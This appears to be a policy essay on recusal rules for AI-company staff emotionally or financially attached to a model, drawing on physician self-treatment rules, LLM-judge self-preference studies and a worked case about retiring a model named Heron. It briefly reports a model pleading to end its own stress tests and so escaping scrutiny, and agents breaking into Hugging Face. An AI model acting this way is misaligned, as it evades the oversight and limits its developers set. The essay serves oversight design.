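Some of the self-preference that researchers have measured may be plain error. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer roughly at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by comparing how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. When they reran four earlier sets of experiments this way, the judge's uncertainty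 accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The criticism probably applies less to Pombal and colleagues, who already compare a judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards other models.

Researchers have also tested whether the name on an answer matters. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models paired positive words with their own names and companies more than with competitors'. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences shifted to match. But in *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers swapped the names on cybersecurity plans that different models had written, then had four models judge them. Across 108 comparisons, the judges showed no significant preference for the plan that carried their own name. The tasks may explain the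 difference, since a judge comparing two plans can consider their content as well as the names.

These results are mixed, but they justify never letting a model, or another model from its family, be the only grader of its stress test. Removing the names would probably not be enough, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own output. None of this shows how human staff judge their own work. They may be protecting their reputations, and it would take studies of people to find out how much that matters.

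### Which acts the rule should cover

A company could list the acts its rule covers, as RACS does for surgeons. The list would separate the decision itself from designing tests, running them and interpreting the results.

An employee attached to a model should have no vote on when to retire it, whether to keep it available after retirement, or whether it is safe to release. She should not choose her own replacement either, since she could pick a colleague who shares her view.

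Excluding her from designing stress tests would be wasteful, because she may know better than anyone where the model is likely to fail. The company could let her add scenarios but not remove them. An unnecessary scenario usually only takes extra time, but if she removes one that would have exposed a failure, nobody may ever find that failure. The team should also report results for each scenario separately, or she could lower the overall failure rate by adding easy ones.

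An attached employee could start an automated test with little risk if the team fixes the number of runs in advance, because she would then have little room for discretion. In a long conversation, the tester chooses each reply and decides when to stop, so someone else should conduct it, or at least sit beside the attached employee with the authority to continue.

To interpret the results, two unattached colleagues could read the transcripts and record their verdicts before they hear from the attached staff member. She could then send them her explanation, and they could change their verdicts if it persuaded them. The order matters because readers who have heard an innocent explanation may find it hard to set aside when they judge the transcripts.

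The same limits suit an employee who would be judging her own work, but she should still be the one to correct the faults that others find, because she is the person best able to repair the model. Attached staff can also keep training the model and answering customers' questions about it.

### What a recused employee may still do

Recusal comes in degrees. An employee might declare her attachment and keep her vote, advise without voting, answer only factual questions, or take no part in the decision. Medical bodies generally still let a physician who steps back speak. Priority Health tells physicians to send any suggestions about a relative's hospital care to the practitioner in charge. The NC Medical Board allows physicians to suggest over-the-counter medicines "as a lay person might".

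Physicians in the focus groups for *Examining Physicians' Approaches to Treating Relatives in Primary Health Care Centers* described a similar compromise. One would tell a relative to ask her own doctor whether she needed further investigation, because doctors sometimes forget and welcome a reminder, but would leave the decision to that doctor, "without interfering with the management plan".

The rule should state what staff who step back may still do. *Role conflicts of physicians and their family members* calls for a clearer understanding of the physician's role when a relative is ill, and AI staff attached to a model would need similar clarity about their own role. Without it, a cautious employee might withhold a fact the panel needs, or someone else might lobby its members informally.

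A recused employee could give the panel facts, such as which prompts have produced strange answers or which researchers still depend on the model. She could also say what she thinks the facts mean and argue openly for keeping the model. The panel can check her facts more easily than her opinions or arguments. It should know when it is reading an argument, so that it can look for what she left out.

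Staff who step back from the decision should preferably give their views in writing. Colleagues can check a written claim against the transcripts, and someone who wants the model retired can answer it. If the decision turns out badly, the company can see what the panel knew. Staff who favour retirement should have to put their case in writing too, or the panel will hear their side only informally.

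Someone who loses her vote on a decision can still influence it. A memo from a co-founder may carry more weight than a junior panel member's vote, and an eloquent memo can pass on its writer's bias along with her knowledge. Panel members could limit this by recording a provisional view before they read the memo and explaining any later change.

### Weighing bias against expertise

A company might still do better to let attached experts vote, if their extra knowledge outweighs their bias. There is good evidence of this tradeoff in research funding. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, and Li warns that seeking impartial reviewers may lead to worse funding decisions.

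This result counts against a simple ban on attached experts, although favouring one's own field differs from being fond of a model. An American Economic Association article on the study argues that funders need creative ways to use researchers' expertise without letting in their biases. One way to try this is to let attached experts advise but not vote.

A short calculation shows when it would help. Suppose that each member of a panel estimates the chance that a model will fail seriously after release, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company uses the average. Each estimate is the true value, plus a bias b that all the members share, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average out to zero in the long run, and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. In a panel of n people, the expected squared error of the average is

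b² + s²/n

Adding members to a panel reduces the effect of their individual errors, since some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. Suppose the true chance of failure is 0.40 and three attached experts share a tendency to underestimate it by 0.15. With individual errors of +0.10, −0.04 and −0.06, they would estimate 0.35, 0.21 and 0.19. The individual errors cancel, but the average estimate is 0.25, still 0.15 too low.

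The table compares three kinds of panel. All the values of b and s are invented.

| Who decides | b | s | Error with one person | Error with three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached experts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0325 | 0.0258 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0133 |
| Outsiders who read the experts' written evidence | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0169 | 0.0073 |

An attached expert deciding alone does better than an outsider who has not read the evidence, because her knowledge makes up for her bias. If three people decide, such outsiders have about half the experts' expected error, because averaging removes most of the outsiders' disadvantage but none of the experts' bias. Three outsiders who have read the written evidence do best. They pick up some of the experts' bias, but their individual errors are much smaller.

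These rankings depend on the numbers. With three people on each panel, the outsiders who have not read the evidence beat the experts only if the experts' shared bias is above 0.10. Reading the evidence helps three outsiders if it gives them a shared bias of less than about 0.09, but hurts them if they pick up nearly all of the experts' 0.15.

Outsiders may also share a bias. If all three wanted the model released on schedule and underestimated the risk by more than about 0.11, the three attached experts would do better. A company cannot make b zero just by choosing people who have never used the model.

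The calculation also gives some support to letting one attached expert vote. If she joins two outsiders who have not read her evidence, the panel's shared bias is diluted to 0.05 and its expected error is 0.0125. That is slightly lower than the 0.0133 for three outsiders who have not read the experts' evidence, but well above the 0.0073 for three who have. So if a company cannot get its experts to write down what they know, or its panel to read it, one attached member may be better than none.

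Mixed panels of AI judges show a similar benefit. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including a variety of families.

Nobody has measured b or s for staff at an AI company. The formula also assumes that individual errors are independent, which is doubtful for three colleagues who have read the same memo and talk every day. A company could get rough values for b and s by giving attached and unattached staff the same old transcripts, from models whose later failures it already knows, and comparing their estimates with what happened.

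## Exceptions for emergencies, missing expertise and minor matters

A company can replace an attached employee only if someone else is qualified and there is time to call them in. Physicians have the same problem when a relative falls ill far from a hospital, and the medical rules allow exceptions in such cases.

### The medical exceptions and their limits

The AMA allows physicians to treat themselves or their relatives in two circumstances. One is an emergency or an isolated setting where no other qualified physician is available. Physicians then "should not hesitate" to act, which is closer to a duty than a permission. If a doctor's father collapses at a remote campsite, she would be wrong to hold back because of the general rule. But the exception lasts only "until another physician becomes available". Once her father reaches a hospital, the doctors there take over, even if she would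 rather stay in charge.

The other exception covers "short-term, minor problems". It does not require that other physicians be unavailable, and the AMA says only that such treatment may be acceptable.

The North Carolina Medical Board has listed four exceptions since July 2025. In an emergency, physicians may treat relatives until another qualified provider can take over. If a relative cannot get a prescribed medicine or see a qualified provider, physicians may write a short-term prescription to last until the relative can. They may treat acute minor illnesses within their competence, such as a fungal infection caused by antibiotics, but the board expects them not to treat recurring acute problems. They may also suggest over-the-counter medicines.

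Geiderman, Marco and Iserson (2019), in *Emergency physician care of family members, friends, colleagues and self*, objected that the AMA does not define "emergency", "short-term" or "minor". Emergency physicians always work in an emergency department, so they could read the emergency exception as covering every relative who arrives as a patient. The paper asked professional societies for clearer guidance. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) then published a policy, *Treatment of Family, Friends, Colleagues, and Self* (2020), which advises emergency physicians not to treat relatives, close friends, colleagues or themselves except in "several limited and specific circumstances", in which they "may or should" do so. Like the AMA, ACEP treats some exceptions as duties.

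Geiderman and colleagues think treating a relative's minor, passing complaint is usually acceptable if the physician can stay objective, nobody is under pressure, and a mistake would do little harm. They also describe a complaint that only looked minor. An emergency physician's father phoned her about a few days of heartburn, and she asked a colleague in a lift which acid-reducing drug to use. Two days later her father had a heart attack and died in her department.

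The AMA also expects a physician who uses an exception to keep a record and inform the patient's regular physician. North Carolina's board calls informing the regular physician "prudent" and forbids treatment outside the treating physician's training. Geiderman and colleagues think record-keeping is unrealistic at home, where a physician who examines her child's ear in the middle of the night has nowhere to file a note. They argue that a rule most people will break is a poor moral norm.

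### An attached engineer alone on duty

Suppose an engineer attached to a model is alone on the night shift when the model starts deleting a customer's files. She should stop it at once. Her attachment may tempt her to wait for an innocent explanation, so the company should tell her plainly in its rule not to hesitate, as the AMA tells physicians. Stopping the model without good reason would interrupt customers' service for a few hours, but if she waits, they may lose files that nobody can restore.

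Once she has stopped the model, the emergency is over and her authority ends. Someone else should decide whether to restart it and how serious the failure was. In a hospital, another doctor will usually come on shift, but at a company, nobody might take over unless she calls them. The rule should name a deputy for her to call immediately, and a senior manager who takes over if the deputy has not answered within, say, an hour.

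The engineer's handover note should record what the model was doing, when she noticed, what she switched off and what she left running. Geiderman and colleagues' objection to record-keeping is weaker here, because a company's computers log most of these events automatically. But the logs won't show why she waited twenty minutes, so she has to write that down. The Washington Medical Commission wants physicians to put such notes in the patient's medical records, and the engineer should file hers where the next team will look, not in a private message to a friend.

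She should also stay within her competence. Knowing how to shut a model down does not qualify her to retrain it overnight to prevent the fault from recurring.

### Halting a test for the model's sake

It is less clear whether an attached employee may use the emergency exception to protect the model itself. Suppose she is watching an automated stress test overnight and the model begins to plead with the tester to stop.

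The medical exception exists for the patient's benefit, and if the model is a moral patient, it may need help too. The team can save a paused conversation and continue it in the morning, so an attached staff member who pauses it by mistake delays the work by one night. If she is right to be concerned but does nothing, the model may suffer for hours, which nobody can undo.

On the other hand, physicians can recognize a cardiac arrest, whereas researchers have no agreed sign that a model is suffering, and a model's reports about itself are unreliable. Testers put a model under pressure on purpose, so apparent distress may show only that the test is working. The colonel who stopped the mine-clearing robot's test could have claimed the emergency exception. Pleading also creates a safety problem if it works, as it did on some of Horstmann's participants, because a model could end its own tests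 and escape scrutiny that a quieter model would face.

These are good reasons not to let her cancel the test, but they are weaker reasons against a short pause. A company could allow her one pause of a few hours if she cannot reach an unattached colleague first. An unattached colleague would then decide whether to resume. If nobody resumes the test, the company should count it as unfinished, not as passed. Otherwise she could protect the model from a bad result by pausing at the right moment.

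### Routine work and short extensions

Routine maintenance is like treating a minor ailment. An attached engineer can restart a crashed server or correct a mistake in the model's public documentation without asking anyone. As with the father's heartburn, though, something that looks minor can be serious. Changing one line of the model's standing instructions takes a minute but could affect every conversation, including those in a stress test. The company should therefore define minor work by how much damage a mistake could do, not by how long the work takes.

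North Carolina's limit on recurrent problems is also worth copying. If an engineer has restarted the same server five times in a week, a colleague should find out why.

A short delay in retiring a model is comparable to a bridging prescription. If the replacement fails for an important customer the day before the old model is due to be retired, a manager attached to the old model could keep it running for a week while the panel meets. Any further extension should need the panel's approval, because repeated short extensions could postpone the retirement indefinitely.

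### When only attached staff know enough

A team with knowledge nobody else has is in a similar position to a doctor in an isolated setting. If only two engineers know how to run an old model, and both are fond of it, they will have to take part in any decision that cannot wait.

A remote island's only doctor cannot help the shortage, but a company may have only two such engineers because it never trained a third. The company should therefore have to set a date by which it will train a colleague or find an outsider, and the exception should end on that date. A model's retirement will seldom justify the exception, since Anthropic's 60 days' notice should often be long enough to teach someone what the decision requires.

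Someone should also check the claim that nobody else is qualified. The AMA's condition is that no other qualified physician is available, which is much stricter than requiring the relative to be the best physician for the job. The plastic surgeons who operated on relatives because they thought themselves the best choice would not meet it in a city with other competent surgeons available.

An employee who claims unique knowledge should have to say what she knows that others do not. A manager outside her team can then ask whether a colleague could learn it in time. If no colleague can, the company should look for someone outside the company.

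### Outside evaluators in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it, ongoing access like an employee's. According to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), these evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same that month.

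On 29 September, six companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for them.

Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged information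 or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

Other evaluators have fewer rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The six METR staff cannot freely consult their colleagues at METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

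METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. But outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

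That assessment did not fulfil Amodei's commitment. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment had begun well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

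OpenAI moved more slowly. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four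 firms*.

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's assessors without being pre-approved by OpenAI, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

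Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These limits matter for recusal because an attached tester who has recused themselves may be the person an assessor most needs to question.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

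Anthropic and OpenAI would now struggle to argue that only an attached tester is qualified to interpret a stress test, but outside investigators have limited time. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The magazine's parent organisation is in litigation with OpenAI, but the investigators themselves acknowledged these limits.

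Outsiders are less help with the other decisions. None of the assignments described here includes deciding when to retire a model, and a visiting evaluator is unlikely to be on duty if someone has to stop a model at night. Smaller developers may have no embedded evaluators.

An outsider can also have ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step back from an audit. These ties are to people, not to a model, but they could still make an evaluator reluctant to report a friend's mistake. An evaluator who works with a model for months may also grow fond of it, so the company should ask her the same questions about attachment that it asks its own staff.

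## A worked case and the signs that the rule is failing

### How often physicians treat their relatives anyway

North Carolina's medical board had been advising physicians against treating relatives for twenty years when it surveyed them in the summer of 2011. *The limits of treating loved ones* (American Medical News, 2012) reports that, of the more than 1,000 who replied, 84.6% had treated or prescribed for an immediate relative, a partner or a close friend, and 54.9% had treated or prescribed for themselves. (The 54.9% is from the article's table; its text says "nearly half".) The 84.6% is close to the 83% who had prescribed for a relative in *When physicians treat members of their own families*, which predates the AMA's 1993 rule.

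The survey does not show how many physicians broke the rule, because its questions did not separate treatment the board accepts, such as ear drops on holiday, from treatment it does not accept, such as years of antidepressants. The sample was also self-selected, and physicians who resented the rule probably had more reason to reply. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *The results are in. . .Online Web survey on self treatment*, the survey was open on the board's website for about three weeks, and more than 700 people added written comments.

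Respondents resented only part of the rule. 83% said they should not be able to prescribe controlled substances to themselves or people close to them, and the board cited this kind of feedback when it voted that September to pursue a binding ban. Yet 35.4% thought physicians should treat themselves or people close to them even for problems outside their own training or practice.

A random sample gives somewhat better evidence. Gendel, Brooks and colleagues (2012), in *Self-prescribed and other informal care provided by physicians*, wrote to 2,500 randomly chosen physicians in Colorado and got 600 usable replies. Respondents frequently gave informal care to family and friends. Those who prescribed addictive drugs outside the office also informally treated more chronic conditions and major illnesses than those who did not routinely prescribe such drugs there.

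Germany and Japan have no professional guideline on treating relatives, so surveys there show what physicians do without one. In *General practitioners treating their own family members*, 380 of 393 German general practitioners (96.7%) had treated a relative in the previous 12 months, and 83.7% were the regular doctor of at least one. *Japanese primary care physicians' experience in treating their family members* (Matsunaga, Kaneko and colleagues, 2022) found that 370 of 466 physicians (79%) had treated a relative in recent years, and about half of those had managed a relative's chronic condition. Only 23.3% of the Japanese physicians invited took part, compared with 39.8% of the Germans.

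North Carolina's figure is about the same as Japan's, even though only North Carolina has a rule. This does not prove the rule useless, because the surveys covered different periods and relationships. A rule could also stop many physicians from managing a father's heart failure without changing the share who ever treat a relative.

In the German survey, between 53% and 66% of the doctors kept no record of treating a relative who was not a registered patient of the practice, depending on which relative it was. (The paper's text calls these treatments documented, but its tables list them as undocumented.) When the relative was registered, only 4% to 17% kept none. Registration may help because it gives the doctor a file to write in, although doctors who register their relatives may be more careful anyway. Matsunaga and colleagues reported nothing about record-keeping.

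### Why they do it

The German doctors rated possible reasons for treating relatives from 0 (never the reason) to 5 (very often). Practical advantages, such as a shorter wait, came first with an average of 4.32. The relatives' confidence in the doctor averaged 4.18. The lack of any other general practitioner averaged 0.54, although the AMA had this situation in mind when it allowed treatment in isolated settings.

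Doctors seldom refused to treat relatives because they worried about losing objectivity, the concern behind the medical rule. As a reason for refusing, difficulty staying objective averaged 1.98, well below the 3.33 for treatment outside the doctor's field. In *A Doctor in the House*, a smaller study, a quarter of the doctors had turned down relatives because they feared losing objectivity or misreading symptoms, but more than three-quarters had treated family members.

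Relatives also ask for treatment, and many physicians find it hard to refuse. In Japan, a request from the family was the most common reason for treating relatives. A Saudi physician in *Examining Physicians’ Approaches to Treating Relatives in Primary Health Care Centers* said that refusing even a grandfather's friend would bring stigma on the family. Another granted requests partly hoping to benefit later from the other person's line of work.

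Some physicians do not know the rule exists. In Japan, 72.5% were unaware of the European and American guidelines. Scott Kirby, then the North Carolina board's medical director, told American Medical News that some physicians there said they did not know about the board's policy, while others found it vague or intrusive, or thought they knew their relatives best. One surgeon with 40 years' experience commented on the board's website that it was laughable to drive his wife to an emergency room on a Sunday for a urinary infection, a condition he treated every day.

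Obeying the rule can also have drawbacks. Uninsured relatives used to come to another commenter, Cheryl McNeil, with poison ivy and other ailments. She had begun turning them away because of the policy, and it did not feel right to her. But a rule also gives physicians an excuse to refuse when relatives press them. Mari Robinson, who ran the Texas Medical Board, said her board was happy to be that excuse.

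### The physician in the North Carolina scenario

In April 2026 the NC Medical Board published a scenario based on problems that often reach its disciplinary committee. A family physician, whom the board calls MD, has practised for 30 years with a clean record. A pharmacist phones to tell him he should not be prescribing for his immediate family. He sounds irritated, replies that he is well qualified to treat them, and says he will continue. The pharmacist complains to the board, which obtains the prescription records for him, his mother, his wife and his two sons.

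MD took over his mother's prescriptions about two years ago, when her doctor retired. He has kept her on the same doses of a thyroid drug, a statin and an antidepressant, apparently without examining her or ordering blood tests. She has looked for a new doctor, but the practices she called were not taking new Medicare patients. The board says this goes beyond what the rule allows because he is managing chronic conditions. It could have defended refills for a limited time while she searched, but says his failure to examine her or document the care would almost certainly breach the standard of care anyway.

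MD's sons, aged 14 and 17, caught strep throat over the Thanksgiving break. He prescribed penicillin, wrote down the diagnosis and sent a note to their paediatrician. This is acceptable, provided he also did the proper diagnostic tests.

MD has prescribed his wife a weight-loss drug and various long-term medicines without examining her or keeping a record, mainly to save her the trouble of appointments. He has also prescribed her a cough syrup containing an opioid, and himself an opioid after shoulder surgery. The opioid prescriptions clearly violate the state's regulations and would probably lead to discipline. The NC Medical Board also faults the rest of his prescribing for his wife. It does not rule separately on the ordinary drugs he prescribes for himself, but in its position statement it advises physicians against managing their own chronic conditions.

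One reader, Sidney Fortney, asked whether MD would have satisfied the board by keeping a notebook of vital signs, examinations and symptoms. The reply on the board's website was that care of relatives must meet the same minimum standards as any other care. A notebook would have helped MD show that he had examined his mother, but it would not have made him a suitable person to manage her conditions for two years.

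The board judged each act separately, so it could accept the physician's treatment of his sons and still fault his treatment of his mother. It also relied on someone outside the family to report the problem. The pharmacist could see the prescriptions and had nothing to lose by reporting them, whereas the mother and wife had the convenience of getting their drugs without an appointment.

### Six people at an invented AI company

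Suppose a company plans to retire a model named Heron in 90 days and move its users to a successor. Like Anthropic, it will keep the weights and interview the model before retiring it. A panel will set the final date and decide, partly based on a new stress test, whether subscribers may keep using Heron afterwards.

Under the company's rule, panel members give up their vote if a bond with the model, a part in making it or a financial stake could reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They may still submit written evidence. A customer support worker reads the panel's minutes, recognises the chair's name from a public essay against the retirement, and tells the compliance officer. The officer, who has never worked on Heron, looks into the chair and five other people.

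The chair spent eighteen months training Heron's character. In her essay, she argues that no later model has Heron's warmth and that the company should keep Heron running. Under the rule, she must give up both the chair and her vote. Her work on Heron's character is enough to disqualify her, since the panel will be judging what she made. The essay is further evidence of a bond because it is about Heron in particular. She may send the panel her case for keeping Heron, but she may not choose the next chair. The panel should vote again on anything it decided while she presided.

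A tester on the stress-test team has told his manager that he is fond of Heron. He starts automated runs, but other people wrote the scenarios and fixed the number of runs at 300, and two colleagues who have no bond with Heron will read the transcripts. The rule allows this because he has almost no decisions to make. The officer finds one gap in the protocol, which lets him discard a run if the software crashes. He could use this to hide a bad result, so she requires him to keep every discarded transcript and has a colleague confirm each crash.

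A welfare researcher on the panel thinks AI models may be moral patients and has often said the company retires them too quickly. She has never worked on Heron and has barely used it. A product manager wants her removed for bias, but the officer lets her stay and vote. Her view is a moral belief about every model the company makes, and she has no bond with Heron.

The product manager who complained about her is also on the panel. He has no attachment to Heron, but he will receive a bonus worth a fifth of his salary if enough people use the successor by December. Retiring Heron early would push its users towards the successor, so the rule bars him from taking part in the decision. The officer doesn't have to prove that the bonus has influenced him, because his contract shows the stake. He should still give the panel his figures on what Heron costs to run, with the bonus disclosed at the top.

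In the fifth case, an engineer with a strong bond to Heron was alone on duty when it began sending one customer's messages to another. She shut it down within four minutes and called her deputy, who said he would be online in half an hour. While she waited, she found what she thought was the cause, fixed it and restarted Heron. Then she wrote a full note of what she had done.

The emergency exception covers the shutdown but not the restart, because by then the leak had stopped and someone else was about to take over. Her note does not excuse the restart, though it lets the deputy check the repair. If no one had answered her calls and a hospital had depended on Heron that night, the officer might have accepted a brief restart with the faulty function switched off. Similarly, the medical board might have accepted a few refills for MD's mother.

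The last person is an engineer, also fond of Heron, who fixed a broken link on the page that tells users how to move to the successor. The rule allows this because anyone can see the change in the page's history and reverse it in seconds. He needs no permission and no record beyond that history. But if he had also changed "Heron will close on 1 March" to "Heron may close on 1 March", he would have broken the rule, because that edit would misstate the panel's decision to users.

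### Signs of failure

The support worker recognised a name by chance. The compliance officer cannot count on that, so she should look herself for several signs that the rule is failing.

If nobody has declared a bond with any model after a year, perhaps nobody has one. An anonymous questionnaire can test this. If 12 of 40 staff report a strong bond anonymously and none of them has declared it, some may not know the rule, like the physicians Kirby described, while others may fear losing their vote. The company can explain the rule to the first group. It can reassure the second by showing that people who declare a bond keep their jobs, their access to the model and a real chance to put their case.

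Missing records are easier to find. Every few months the officer could choose 20 interventions at random, such as shutdowns, pauses and extensions, and check whether each has the required note. The German doctors wrote least about relatives who had no file at the practice, which suggests that notes will be scarcest when staff settle something by telephone or in a private chat. If the officer finds a gap, she should check the same person's other interventions, because the Colorado physicians who took risks with addictive drugs also provided more informal care of other kinds.

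Influence through private channels leaves fewer traces. One clue is a panel member who drops a provisional view without citing anything in the written evidence. Another is an argument that appears in the minutes although nobody submitted it. Either may have an innocent explanation, since colleagues think about a decision between meetings. The company can ask panel members to note who approached them about the decision and what was said. It should also watch for favours, such as a recused tester offering to help with a panel member's project. Such favours are hard to detect, but trying to monitor every conversation would do more harm than the favours do.

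Even if each recusal is correct, the panel may end up with only sceptics. Suppose the officer has removed nine people for attachment in two years and nobody for a financial stake. Either the company pays no bonuses that depend on new models, or she is not applying the rule to financial stakes. She should also check whether the panel ever discusses a model's possible interests. If it never does, the company could appoint someone like the welfare researcher, who takes the question seriously and has no bond with the model.

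The company may also lose expertise. The panel might send the engineering team questions that only recused staff can answer, or Heron's successor might fail in a way that a recused employee had predicted in a memo nobody read. Canadian Healthcare Network's *Some Ontario doctors can treat family members as regulatory college relaxes rules* (2025) reports that the province's regulator loosened its restrictions on treating relatives amid a shortage of doctors, but still barred doctors from prescribing narcotics to people close to them except in an emergency. A company can similarly relax its limits on advice and testing first, while keeping its limits on votes.

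### An audit of early stops

All these signs concern how staff follow the rule. A company can also run an experiment to find out whether attached testers behave differently than unattached ones. The numbers below are invented.

The company takes 120 long test conversations with a model that is not awaiting a release decision. It randomly assigns 60 to testers who have declared a bond with the model and 60 to testers who have none. Each conversation has a planned length, but the tester may end it early. Attached testers end 18 of their 60 conversations early (30%), and the others end 6 of 60 early (10%).

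Chance alone could produce some gap, so the company compares the one it found with the gaps it would expect if both groups really stopped equally often. Across both groups, testers stopped 24 of 120 conversations, or 20%. The calculation is

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 2.7

The denominator, about 0.073, is the typical size of a gap due to chance, and the observed gap is 2.7 times as large. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least this big in either direction would occur about 6 times in 1,000. The true gap could still be much smaller or larger than 20 points, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34 points.

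A small developer might miss the same difference. With the same percentages but only 20 conversations in each group, z would be 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, and they may not be. Suppose each group consists of six testers with ten conversations each. If one attached tester is impatient and stops nearly every conversation early, he could account for half of the 18. A correlation of 0.1 between conversations run by the same tester would reduce z to about 2.0, and a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to about 1.6. The company should look at each tester's results before drawing a conclusion about the group.

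Random assignment makes the two sets of conversations comparable, but the company did not assign testers to be attached or unattached. Attached testers may have spent more time with the model, and experienced testers may stop early because they can see sooner where a conversation is going. To separate the effect of attachment from that of experience, the company could compare attached and unattached testers who have spent a similar number of hours with the model.

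The gap also does not show which group was right. Attached testers may have stopped out of pity just before the model would have failed. It is equally possible that they stopped when there was nothing left to learn and the others wasted hours by carrying on. A company that treated the unattached testers as the standard would be assuming that they were right.

The company can check by resuming the 24 stopped conversations from their saved transcripts, with new testers who do not know who stopped them. If the model fails seriously in 5 of the 18 that attached testers ended, stopping early kept the company from seeing failures it needed to know about. If the model fails in none, the result is only weakly reassuring, because a true failure rate of up to about 15% could still produce no failures in 18 attempts.
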